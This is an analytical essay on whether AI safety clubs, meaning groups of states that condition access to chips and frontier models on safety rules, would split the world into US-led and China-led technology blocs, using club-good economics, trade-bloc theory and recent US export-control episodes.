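# Would AI safety clubs harden rival US-led and China-led technology blocs?

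## What an AI safety club is and what it means for blocs to form

An AI safety club is a group of states that grants access to AI technology or markets only to those that meet agreed safety requirements. The technology might be advanced chips, time on large computers, or frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The requirement might be a law that makes developers submit such models to independent testing before release. The fullest versions of the idea are still proposals, mostly by American and British authors since 2023. Two related groupings already exist. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, dates from December 2025. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), set up on China's initiative, began work in Shanghai in July 2026.

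The dispute is about how countries outside such a club would respond to it. For example, a government might want several thousand advanced chips for a national data centre, which the club will sell only once the country has a testing law. The government may pass the law because it values the chips more than the freedom to skip the tests. Or it may decide that foreigners should not write its laws, buy Chinese hardware, and find ten years later that its engineers, software and contracts fit only the Chinese system. Some people expect most governments to pass the law, so that safety norms spread outward from the club. Others expect enough governments to refuse that the world divides into a US-led and a China-led technology bloc.

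### Why tie safety to access

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) defines a public good as something that is available to all and that one party can use without leaving less for others. Much of AI safety fits this definition. If a country stops its developers from releasing a model that helps people build pathogens, people everywhere are safer, including those whose governments did nothing. So each government has a reason to leave this work to others.

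A club good differs from a public good in that members can exclude outsiders from it. A chip is technically a private good, since two countries cannot both install it, but what matters here is that the seller can refuse to supply it. An AI safety club offers countries access to something it can withhold, such as chips, if they contribute to a public good. The economist William Nordhaus proposed the same arrangement for climate policy, with tariffs on non-members as the penalty.

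States have two reasons to want this for AI. First, harm crosses borders. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that a trained model is a digital file, which a thief can copy exactly and carry on ordinary storage. Running a model takes far less computing power than building it, so one stolen from a careless country can be used in many others. Second, states compete. A state that thinks lax rules give its firms an edge will be tempted to loosen its own, and so will its neighbours. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adds that governments may relax their laws to attract capital and talent. A state that adopts strict rules alone could therefore lose its developers and still face the danger.

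A club's entry conditions matter as much as the benefits it offers. A safety condition concerns how AI is built, tested, secured or used, and any state could meet it whatever its alliances. A political condition concerns a state's alliances, regime type or dealings with a rival power. Vietnam, for example, could adopt a model-testing law next year but could not become a liberal democracy in that time, so a club that required members to be liberal democracies would in practice exclude it.

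### What each proposal would withhold

Trager and colleagues propose the design closest to a pure safety condition. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, and national regulators would oversee individual firms. The organization would certify a country if its laws matched international minimum standards and it could enforce them. In one version, a country would have to license every frontier model whose training takes more than about 10^24 arithmetic operations and every data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.

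A country that fails certification loses export markets, because members refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified places. It may also lose its supply of chips. Members would have to write these trade bans into their own law to keep their certificates. This is clever because punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort that each state would rather leave to others, whereas here the punishment happens by default and a government would have to spend effort to prevent it. But the scheme is brittle, and Trager and colleagues concede that the exit of a key state could set off a cascade of weakening or collapse. Even so, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the body could start small, with a few major players founding it and their trade rules drawing in the rest.

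Their main precedent is aviation. A United Nations agency audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and the American regulator can bar airlines from states that fall short. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the same international standards. Rivals can therefore share a certification system that has real penalties. But the great powers' interests align in aviation, and Trager and colleagues say they do not in AI, because a state might use inspections to learn what a rival's laboratories can do. They also expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, because existing export controls depend on other factors too. A country could then meet every safety standard and still be denied chips on political grounds.

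*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which states without a certified system of frontier regulation could not import advanced chips.

O'Keefe would withhold more: chips, large amounts of cloud computing, and the weights (the trained parameters) of models known to be dangerous. In return, members would regulate their own frontier developers and share the gains, especially with poorer members, through subsidised model access, reserved computing capacity or cash. The sharing has to be generous, partly because China may offer technological aid with fewer conditions. It also has to guard against the risk that a state joins, collects chips and model weights, and then leaves. Nobody has yet designed a valuable benefit that becomes useless to a member that defects. O'Keefe puts the United States and its democratic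 allies at the core but would admit most states willing to accept these terms, and leaves open whether members must be democracies.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a more political coalition, an "entente" of democracies that would block adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment and use AI to gain military superiority. It would offer AI's benefits to a widening circle of countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". A country could not meet that condition through model testing alone. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the whole strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests.

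In June 2026 came a second version, from Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with more safety in it. Coalition members would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression, and they would help defend one another. Chips and the machines for making them would move freely inside the coalition while members denied them to adversaries, so that staying out became "less and less attractive". Aligned democracies would start, and others prepared to meet the coalition's standards would follow, ideally until the whole world had joined. If the world does not join, the coalition is supposed to "contain and outcompete" the regimes committed to repression. The plan, in other words, hopes for attraction and keeps a bloc in reserve. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, who would bear the cost of the chip controls.)

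Two days after that essay appeared, Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objected that the dangers it describes extend beyond the coalition. A pathogen designed with a model's help threatens people whatever their government's alliances. Checking for such dangers requires access wherever they arise, including in unfriendly countries, and countries asked to obey rules will want a say in writing them. Developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits. Ryan would instead start a process in the UN General Assembly on verifying frontier AI, and give a body broader than any coalition the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

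The strength of this objection depends on chips. A club tries to limit danger from outside its borders by denying other states the hardware they need to build dangerous models. If those states can build or copy such a model anyway, the club has neither inspectors there nor leverage over them. O'Keefe acknowledges that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the scheme unless China joined. Ryan's alternative faces obstacles too, since the London think tank Chatham House judges enforceable agreements politically untenable for both powers at present. Washington sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty, and Beijing cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training processes. Ryan's complaint about legitimacy still holds, and it bears directly on whether undecided states would join.

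### Which layers a club can hold back

The technology stack is the set of layers AI depends on: minerals and energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. A club can use a layer as leverage only if it can withhold that layer from outsiders, and some layers are much easier to withhold than others.

Chips give the likely members their strongest leverage, and none of these proposals relies on minerals or energy, where those members have no monopoly. In 2024, by O'Keefe's figures, the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made all the machines that print their finest patterns. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 worldwide for each controlled item in nuclear technology. This leverage depends on the assumption, which Belfield states openly, that frontier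 AI will keep needing enormous quantities of the newest chips.

The United States already uses this layer. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), US export controls make access conditional, and a safety requirement could replace the present criteria. Manufacturers would build limits into the chips, so the limits would apply even to an adversary who obtained them. This is an unusual kind of club because the condition is part of the product and the buyer need not join anything.

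A finished data centre on foreign soil is harder to cut off than computing time rented over the internet, so the conditions have to be set before construction. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States keep building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the American lead in computing power. Gulf governments would recognise that security against theft is a safety condition, while a limit on how strong they may become protects the American lead.

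When a developer keeps a model's weights and customers connect over the internet, a government can cut off access almost at once. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The episode shows that this kind of control works, but prospective club members may also have learned from it that they can lose access through no fault of their own. A government can't cut off access this way to open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, because nobody can recall the copies.

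At the level of applications, a club denies outsiders access to its customers. The import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues works at this level, though they admit that software is harder to police than physical goods. Physical goods can be hard to police too, because a gearbox designed with an uncertified model looks like any other gearbox.

### Blocs, and untidiness that is not blocs

Bloc consolidation happens when memberships stop overlapping, technology and rules diverge, and members stand to lose a lot by leaving their group, all at the same time. When many bodies have different rules but overlapping members, the result is only fragmentation, which may be inefficient but doesn't force anyone to choose between them.

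Present-day AI governance looks much more like fragmentation than like two blocs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost every jurisdiction covers the same four functions in similar terms, drawing on the same few international reference points, but that they diverge in nearly everything else. The European Union and South Korea decide which models their rules cover partly by a numerical threshold, while Singapore decides by the kind of output a model produces. A quarter of the instruments govern a single sector, such as finance or the courts. These differences do not sort the jurisdictions into two clusters, as two blocs of rules would. However, the study covers only middle powers, and a country's laws are weak evidence of whose chips it uses.

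The organisations also differ in their principle of membership. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts Western-led groups, which are based on human rights and democracy, with Chinese plans that refer to openness, equality and respect for sovereignty. Blocs could form along this divide. For now, governments engage across it. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, lists a first British–Chinese dialogue on AI alongside Britain's work with allied safety institutes.

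### What each side predicts

Both sides have swing states in mind, meaning countries that are committed to neither the United States nor China and whose choices affect which rules spread. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) gives these states three options: alignment with Washington, integration with China, or non-alignment. It also identifies a role for them in certifying and mediating where the great powers cannot verify each other's claims.

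*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) makes the hardening claim, warning that export controls may split AI into US-aligned and China-aligned ecosystems. The reasoning is roughly that a state rejected by the club, or insulted by its terms, invests in its outside option, meaning whatever it can get without joining. China then gains a customer and a reason to organise its customers. Each year of training engineers and writing software for Chinese systems makes switching later more expensive, so a better offer from the club comes too late. Even a condition meant purely for safety could start this process if governments suspected a political motive.

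Those who expect a club to attract other states point to how badly states want the technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) accordingly advised Washington to use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". Chatham House likewise finds that many developing countries put access to AI ahead of regulating it. But a government that cares mainly about access may either accept the club's tests or go to a supplier that requires none. An advocate's essay, Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), emphasizes that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours in January. But both already had close ties to Washington, and joining is evidence of spreading safety norms only if a member changed how it handles AI to get in.

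A club may also have no safety condition to spread. Kraus found that the word "safety" did not appear in the 2025 AI statement of the G7, the group of rich democracies from which a club would probably grow. A year later, Amodei welcomed an American executive order as a small step towards more government oversight, so the retreat from safety was not final. But if a club's core members do not regulate AI, it can impose only political conditions.

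Both the attraction view and the hardening view predict that America's allies will join an American club, so a growing list of allied members doesn't favor either one. If the attraction view is right, states with no American alliance would change their domestic rules before admission and keep them afterwards, while still trading with China. If the hardening view is right, membership would follow alliances rather than safety practice, so a non-aligned country with strict testing would stay outside while an ally with no testing got in. Countries that belonged to both groups would also start leaving one of them. The strongest test would be a state that refused the club's terms, turned to Chinese suppliers, and later received a softer offer. The attraction view predicts that it would accept, while the hardening view predicts that it would stay out because switching back had become too expensive.

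## How a country chooses between one club, its rival, or both

A government that buys American chips can usually run Chinese AI models too, unless someone makes it choose. So whether AI safety clubs produce blocs depends partly on what a country gains by belonging to both rival clubs. A simple model of a country's choice helps show when blocs would form.

Let *a* be the value to a country of access to the club's technology, and *b* the value of access to a China-led group's technology. These values overlap by an amount *d*, since a ministry that already runs a good American model has less use for a good Chinese one. Meeting the club's safety condition costs *c*, for example in salaries for a testing agency and in delayed products. The club alone is then worth *a* − *c*, the rival alone *b*, and both together *a* + *b* − *d* − *c*.

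Suppose two countries each have *b* = 6, *d* = 3 and *c* = 2. One is eager to join the club and values access at 10, perhaps because it is building large data centres and needs the newest chips. The other is lukewarm and values access at 6. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real country.

| Case | Club alone | Rival alone | Both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager country | 8 | 6 | 11 | Both |
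| Lukewarm country | 4 | 6 | 7 | Both |
| Eager country, exclusivity rule | 8 | 6 | barred | Club |
| Lukewarm country, exclusivity rule | 4 | 6 | barred | Rival |
| Lukewarm country, no rule, *d* = 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | Rival |
| Lukewarm country, no rule, *c* = 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | Rival |

If the club allows members to join its rival too, both countries join both groups and run the safety tests. Now suppose the club adds an exclusivity rule, which bars members from belonging to a rival group (the United States has pressed for something like this in Pax Silica). The eager country gives up the Chinese technology and stays. The lukewarm country leaves and stops running the tests, which it ran only to get the chips, so the club loses half of its safety coverage.

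With these values of *b*, *c* and *d*, the rule drives out every country that values club access at between 5 and 8. A country below 5 (*c* + *d*) would never have joined, and one above 8 (*b* + *c*) stays and drops the rival. The width of that range, *b* − *d*, is the value of what the rival offers and the club does not. The club therefore loses few members to an exclusivity rule when Chinese technology merely duplicates its own, and many when China supplies something different, such as financing.

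Dropping the rule doesn't guarantee that the lukewarm country stays in the club. If *d* rises to 5, perhaps because Chinese open-weight models have become good substitutes, joining both groups is worth 5 and joining the rival alone is worth 6. The same happens if *d* stays at 3 and stricter tests raise *c* to 4. A country that already has the Chinese technology will add the club only if *a* − *d* is greater than *c*. The Chinese technology affects this choice only through *d*, the amount of the club's offer it replaces, because the country gets its value, *b*, either way.

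### Making it costly to stay out

A club can also attract members by making it worse to stay out. Nordhaus (2015) developed this idea for carbon emissions in *Climate Clubs*. Emissions cuts, like AI safety, are a public good that each country would rather leave to others. Members of his club would agree on a minimum domestic carbon price, say $25 a ton, which each could reach through a tax or tradable permits. They would then put a flat tariff on all imports from non-members.

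Nordhaus wants the tariff to get countries to join the club, so it should apply to all their trade, regardless of how much carbon went into the goods. A charge on carbon content, the kind the EU later adopted, would hardly affect American coal-fired power stations, because the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity.

Nordhaus simulated 15 countries and regions under 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. In each version, an algorithm searched for a stable coalition, one in which no group of countries would do better by changing sides. With no tariff, none joined. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, all of them joined at tariffs of 2 percent or more. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5 percent to capture nearly all the possible gains, and at $100, even a 10 percent tariff didn't produce full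 membership.

The United States is an example of how a tariff changes the incentive to join. Suppose the carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States would spend $11.9 billion a year on emissions cuts if it joined and $0.3 billion if it stayed out. It would get most of the climate benefit either way, so it would be $8.2 billion better off outside. With a 4 percent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out and gain $36.7 billion by joining. Joining would then leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

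More than two-thirds of that change comes from what the United States earns by taxing other countries' exports. This part of the result applies least well to AI. A small tariff benefits the country that imposes it, but Nordhaus points out that most other sanctions hurt the sender as well as the target. A club that refuses to sell chips earns nothing from the refusal, and its chipmakers lose the sales. The import bans that Trager and colleagues propose bring in no revenue either. So an AI safety club, unlike Nordhaus's, would need members willing to pay for enforcement.

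The results on strictness probably carry over better. As the target carbon price rises, joining costs more, while the penalty for staying out remains the same. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower when the club required $100 than when it required $50, because most countries preferred to take the penalty. In the small model's terms, raising *c* can reduce the total safety a club obtains. Regions where compliance was expensive stayed out most often. Canada joined in 88 percent of the versions with a tariff and the EU in 83 percent, compared with 63 percent for China, 60 for Brazil, 53 for India and 45 for South Africa.

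Nordhaus also left out payments between members, because no division of the surplus is stable if members can divide it however they like. Suppose three countries split a surplus of 300 equally. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, but another pair can then replace that deal with one that gives both of them more. This matters for O'Keefe's plan to share AI's gains, because a club that pays its poorer members would probably need to fix the formula in advance and rule out renegotiating it.

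But two assumptions limit what the simulations can show about blocs. Nordhaus allowed only one coalition, so his model could not produce two clubs. He did this partly because letting 15 regions sort themselves into any number of groups would give about a trillion arrangements to check. He also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, because the treaty would come with changes to trade law forbidding it.

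### When outsiders retaliate

In *Boon or Bane?*, a draft of an article published in 2021, Hagen and Schneider (2017) dropped the second assumption and let every outsider respond with a tariff of the same size. In the simplest version of their model, all countries are alike, and tariffs help hold a coalition together only if it already has more than (*N* + 1)/2 members, where *N* is the number of countries in the world.

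A tariff costs its target more than it earns the country imposing it, so two countries that impose tariffs on each other are both worse off, and each country wants to be in as few of these disputes as possible. If there are 15 countries, a member of a club of 6 faces tariffs from 9 outsiders. If it left, it would face tariffs from only the 5 remaining members, so it has a reason to leave. In a club of 11, a member faces 4 outsiders and would face 10 members if it left. In a club of 8, it would face 7 countries either way. Tariffs therefore give members a reason to leave a club smaller than 8 and to stay in a larger one.

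Hagen and Schneider then ran a more detailed model of world trade with the same 15 regions and carbon prices as Nordhaus, and checked all 32,767 possible coalitions. When nonmembers retaliated against a club's tariffs, having no club was always a stable outcome, and tariffs helped a coalition only if it accounted for well over half of world output. At a $50 carbon price, for example, a coalition with 32 percent of world output was stable without tariffs but unstable with them. Nordhaus had estimated that the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the sole member of a club with a 2 percent tariff. Hagen and Schneider found that with retaliation it would lose roughly $10 billion, and that China would lose about $30 billion in the same position.

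In the published version, Hagen and Schneider (2021) add that even a successful club can leave the world poorer, because the damage to trade offsets the environmental gain. They identify the United States and Europe as essential members. They also describe a more hopeful 2016 study by Böhringer and colleagues, in which carbon tariffs encouraged cooperation despite the threat of retaliation, though that study did not test whether the club's own members would want to leave. Sesmero and Evans (2022) reviewed this literature in *The potential of trade sanctions to overcome the small coalition paradox* and found little on how sanctions combine with other incentives, or on what happens when states face the same choice year after year. Both gaps matter for AI, where a club would offer rewards and penalties together and revise its terms often.

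In the small model, retaliation of equal size cancels the penalty. With a penalty of 3 on choosing the rival, the lukewarm country under an exclusivity rule prefers the club, by 4 to 3. If the rival then imposes a penalty of 3 on choosing the club, the country prefers the rival again, by 3 to 1.

Whether an AI safety club would start above the threshold depends on how its size is measured. Measured by advanced chips, it would start with far more than half the total, but China could retaliate in minerals or ordinary manufactured goods instead. A club of the United States and a few allies, with Europe hesitating, looks too small to support penalties on everyone else.

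### One large club or two

In Hagen and Schneider's model, countries outside the club retaliate separately and never form a rival group. Trade economists have thought more about rival groups, because in the early 1990s they feared the world was dividing into them. Krugman (1991) observed in *The Move Toward Free Trade Zones* that regional deals and global trade talks had advanced together until about 1980 and had moved in opposite directions since.

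Baldwin (1993), in *A Domino Theory of Regionalism*, explained the rush into regional trade deals by how each deal affected the countries left out. When a trading bloc deepens or grows, exporters in non-member countries lose sales to competitors inside it. They lobby their government to join, and a government that was nearly indifferent decides to do so. The larger bloc shuts exporters in the remaining countries out of more markets, so they lobby harder. After the United States and Mexico announced in 1990 that they would form a free trade area, Canada decided it had to join the negotiations. In Europe, Austria and Sweden moved to join the European Community as it built its single market. This gave Finland and Norway, which sold heavily to Sweden, another reason to apply, and both did in 1992.

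The bloc can stop growing before every country joins. Baldwin ranks countries by how strongly their people object to membership for non-economic reasons, and the bloc grows until the next country's objections outweigh its gains from joining. Baldwin also assumes the bloc admits every applicant and there is only one bloc to join.

With two groups, the order in which countries choose can decide the outcome. Suppose three countries may each join only one group. The club, after safety costs, is worth 11 to an eager country, 5 to a lukewarm one and 3 to a reluctant one, and the rival is worth 6 to each. Every country that joins either group makes that group worth 2 more to the others, through a larger market and more engineers who know its systems. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

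If countries may join only one group, the outcome depends on which country chooses first, even though their preferences stay the same. If the eager country chooses first, it joins the club. The club is then worth 7 to the lukewarm country, which also joins. That raises the club's value to the reluctant country from 3 to 7, so all three end up in the club. If the reluctant country chooses first, it joins the rival. The rival is then worth 8 to the lukewarm country, which follows, while the eager country still prefers the club by 11 to 10. This leaves two blocs, and no country gains by switching. But if countries may join both groups, with *d* at 3, all three end up in both whichever chooses first.

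Admission rules also affect how large a bloc becomes. *Big-Think Regionalism* (Baldwin 2008), a survey of this literature, describes a 1996 model by Yi in which countries join one after another until the whole world is in one bloc, provided that anyone may join. If existing members can refuse applicants and care only about their own gains, the bloc stops growing before it includes every country. A safety condition resembles open admission because a state can meet it by its own efforts, whereas a political condition gives the members something closer to a veto. Governments that a bloc shuts out may push for global talks instead, or form a new bloc among themselves.

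Trade agreements give some reason to think a country could join both clubs. Each member of a free trade area keeps its own tariffs on outsiders, so it can sign as many such agreements as it likes. Members of a customs union must jointly set a single external tariff, which makes it far harder to belong to two. Baldwin notes that working customs unions are rare, and that the usual pattern is a hub with separate agreements with many partners, which then often have reason to sign with one another. The global trade talks that looked dead in 1990 concluded in 1994. In 2008, Baldwin wrote that the spread of regional deals looked nothing like what the models of the early 1990s had assumed.

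But technical rules can make clubs exclusive again. Under the North American agreement, carmakers in Mexico had to buy parts from the United States or Canada to qualify for duty-free sale. For a $20,000 car facing a 5 percent tariff, a carmaker could find it worth paying up to $1,000 extra for a North American part. An AI safety club could similarly certify only data centres that contain no Chinese chips. A country could still sign both agreements, but it would have to build everything twice. In the small model, this makes holding both much less attractive.

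A testing law tends to have the opposite effect. Baldwin observes that governments find it hard to apply consumer protections to one country's products and not another's. A country that adopted model testing to satisfy the club would have trouble justifying an exemption for Chinese models. If the country belonged to both groups, its law would apply the club's safety rules to Chinese products that the club itself could not regulate.

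In *Is Bilateralism Bad?*, Krugman (1989) used a simple model to show that merging the world into fewer trading blocs could lower welfare, and that three blocs were the worst number. A single bloc has no tariffs, and with very many small blocs, nearly everything a consumer buys carries the same tariff, so tariffs barely distort the choice between goods. The harm is greatest between these extremes. Nitsch (1996), in *Do Three Trade Blocs Minimize World Welfare?*, showed that Krugman's result disappears once the model includes transport costs. Krugman also took the number of blocs as given, so his model cannot predict whether two AI blocs would form.

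### What the payoffs leave out

Governments often join groups under pressure, and the pressure may have nothing to do with the group's subject. Baldwin criticises models in which states can punish one another only with tariffs, since in practice they also use development aid, military aid and the stationing of troops. Bismarck used the threat of exclusion from a customs union to bring German-speaking states into a unified Germany. One explanation for the trade deals of the 1990s is that countries in the Americas signed with the United States to find a "safe harbour" from its aggressive trade policy. A state might join an AI safety club under similar pressure, and its membership would then be poor evidence that it valued the chips or the safety rules.

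A country that relies on American troops may choose the club even where *b* is much larger than *a*, because security guarantees can outweigh the technology. The choice may also change the danger a country faces. Using a model of trade and conflict, *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) estimates that Ukraine's economic separation from Russia after 2014 reduced the economic cost of a war to Ukraine but made war more likely. A state on China's border might reasonably fear that cutting its technological ties with China would also make war more likely, and *a* + *b* − *d* − *c* does not include that risk.

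The model also treats a country as one person with one set of preferences. In Baldwin's account, the decision follows from lobbying, and firms lobby harder to avoid losses than to win gains. This is because a new opportunity attracts competitors who reduce the profit, while a firm that has already paid for factories and training stands to lose the return on them. Companies that have built their products on Chinese models would therefore probably lobby harder against an exclusivity rule than companies hoping for American chips would lobby for it. Voters can overrule both groups, as they did in Switzerland when they rejected an agreement on closer economic ties with Europe and effectively ended their government's bid to join the European Community.

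Finally, *a* is worth less if the access might not last. In June 2026, for example, Washington made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two models. Suppose a country bears the safety cost but may then lose the club's technology, while its access to the rival's is certain. Under an exclusivity rule, the eager country from the first example would choose the rival if it put the chance of losing access above one in five. If it could belong to both groups, it would still join the club unless that chance exceeded five in seven, because it would have the Chinese technology to fall back on.

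## When safety conditions become political conditions

A government considering a testing law to get chips will want to know whether the law alone would be enough. The wording of a condition often doesn't settle this, because a security rule can still sort countries by their alliances. It helps to ask whether the club would give access to a politically distant state that met the safety condition, and whether it would refuse an ally that failed it.

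Suppose a club says it will sell chips only for data centres that meet a security standard, and that Vietnam's data centres meet it while Norway's don't. If the club sells to Vietnam and refuses Norway, it is applying a safety condition. If it refuses both, it is applying a political condition as well. If it sells to both, it isn't enforcing its standard. If it refuses Vietnam and sells to Norway, it is choosing buyers by alliance and ignoring the standard.

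No full AI safety club exists yet, so the best evidence comes from US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues. Since January 2025, the US government has tried several quite different ways of deciding who may have American AI.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or the AI Diffusion Rule, set out a worldwide system of conditional access. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, and another to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It eased or tightened these requirements depending on which of three tiers a country was in. The top tier held 18 allies and partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. The middle tier held about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued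 Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

| What a buyer wanted | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | No licence, after a promise not to pass them on | Licences up to a national cap, more for approved data centres | Presumed refusal |
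| Weights of the largest closed models | No licence if the buyer meets security rules | Presumed refusal | Presumed refusal |
| Use of a model over the internet | No new limits | No new limits | No new limits |

The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million units of "total processing performance" through 2027. A chip's score depends on its speed and the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. BIS could double the cap for a government that gave assurances about protecting the chips.

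A data-centre company could get far more by becoming a "validated end user", for which the conditions were concrete. Its server rooms had to be windowless. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The company had to keep the weights of the largest models on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave them to prevent anyone from secretly copying a model. It also had to vet its staff for ties to bottom-tier governments, report its chips to Washington twice a year, and have an accredited outside firm certify its security annually.

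A Vietnamese company that did all this could have held about 320,000 H100s' worth of chips in Vietnam by 2027, more than six times the ordinary allowance for the whole country. A politically distant state therefore had a lot to gain from meeting the safety condition, but it could not have got the same terms as Norway. BIS set the ceilings to keep each company's clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind those needed for the most advanced models. The company could not train a model above the 10^26 line in Vietnam without permission, and its approval depended on an arrangement between Hanoi and Washington that either government could cancel. A Chinese company would have gained nothing from better security, because that would not have taken China off the arms-embargo list.

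The rule applied a real safety condition to allies for model weights, but hardly any for chips. A Norwegian company could buy chips for a data centre with windows and no guards, as long as it certified that it would not resell them to outsiders or rent them out for training the largest models. It could not receive the weights of such a model unless it met the main security rules.

BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. A government had to have measures against diversion, meaning the resale or smuggling of technology to a forbidden user. The country also needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use AI to advance the common security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its partners. Any state can pass an anti-smuggling law, but it is hard to see how a government would create such an ecosystem. The tiers also didn't fully match alliances. Neutral Ireland was in the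 top tier, while Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle one along with 16 other EU countries. The rule's safety conditions all concerned theft and misuse, and neither criterion required a state to test frontier models before release.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule and would not enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Industry and American allies and partners had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026. Had BIS enforced the rule, it would have helped settle the argument about clubs by showing whether middle-tier countries tighten security when they can earn chips by doing so.

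In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that an older rule still required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. The restriction based on a customer's nationality therefore outlasted the offer that rewarded a distant state for good security.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show new frontier models to the government before releasing them. Participation was voluntary. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter with binding terms. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

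The letter reportedly followed a warning from another American company. Researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that unlocked their full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company shut off both models for every customer.

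Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain a product.

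The law firm Mayer Brown considers the use of both powers new. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The military-intelligence regulation names specific countries, so applying it to all foreigners had no precedent. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

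Allies lost access because the order distinguished only between Americans and foreigners. This had some logic, since the trick for getting round the safeguards would work from any country, and a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account in Toronto. But the Diffusion Rule had dealt with the same worry differently, by controlling where weights and chips were and leaving internet access alone. It also exempted employees of American and top-tier companies from the licence requirement for weights, so a French engineer at Anthropic would have needed no licence in 2025.

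The June 12 order refused allies as well as distant states, although no ally had failed to meet a safety condition. The defect was in the models, and no foreign government could have fixed it by changing its laws. So on the two-way test, the order only looks like the work of a club that takes safety seriously.

### What became of the "trusted partners"

European governments tried to regain access to the US models. On June 16, at the G7 summit in Evian, several delegates talked to Lutnick about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) quotes a diplomatic source who said these partners could be countries or companies. The article's sources expected no public statement. The EU had its own interest in access because it wanted to study Mythos, and no European bank had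 yet been able to use the model to check its systems.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, but the controls on Fable 5 remained. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could also use Mythos 5, as could Anthropic's. A British electricity company with excellent security was therefore excluded, while a Briton working for an American electricity company could be given access. If Washington had chosen countries instead of organisations, it would have created something close to a club for frontier models, and its criteria would have been very informative.

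Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it. Fable 5 became available around the world the next day. No agreed list of trusted countries appears to have followed, and with the controls lifted, no country needed an exemption.

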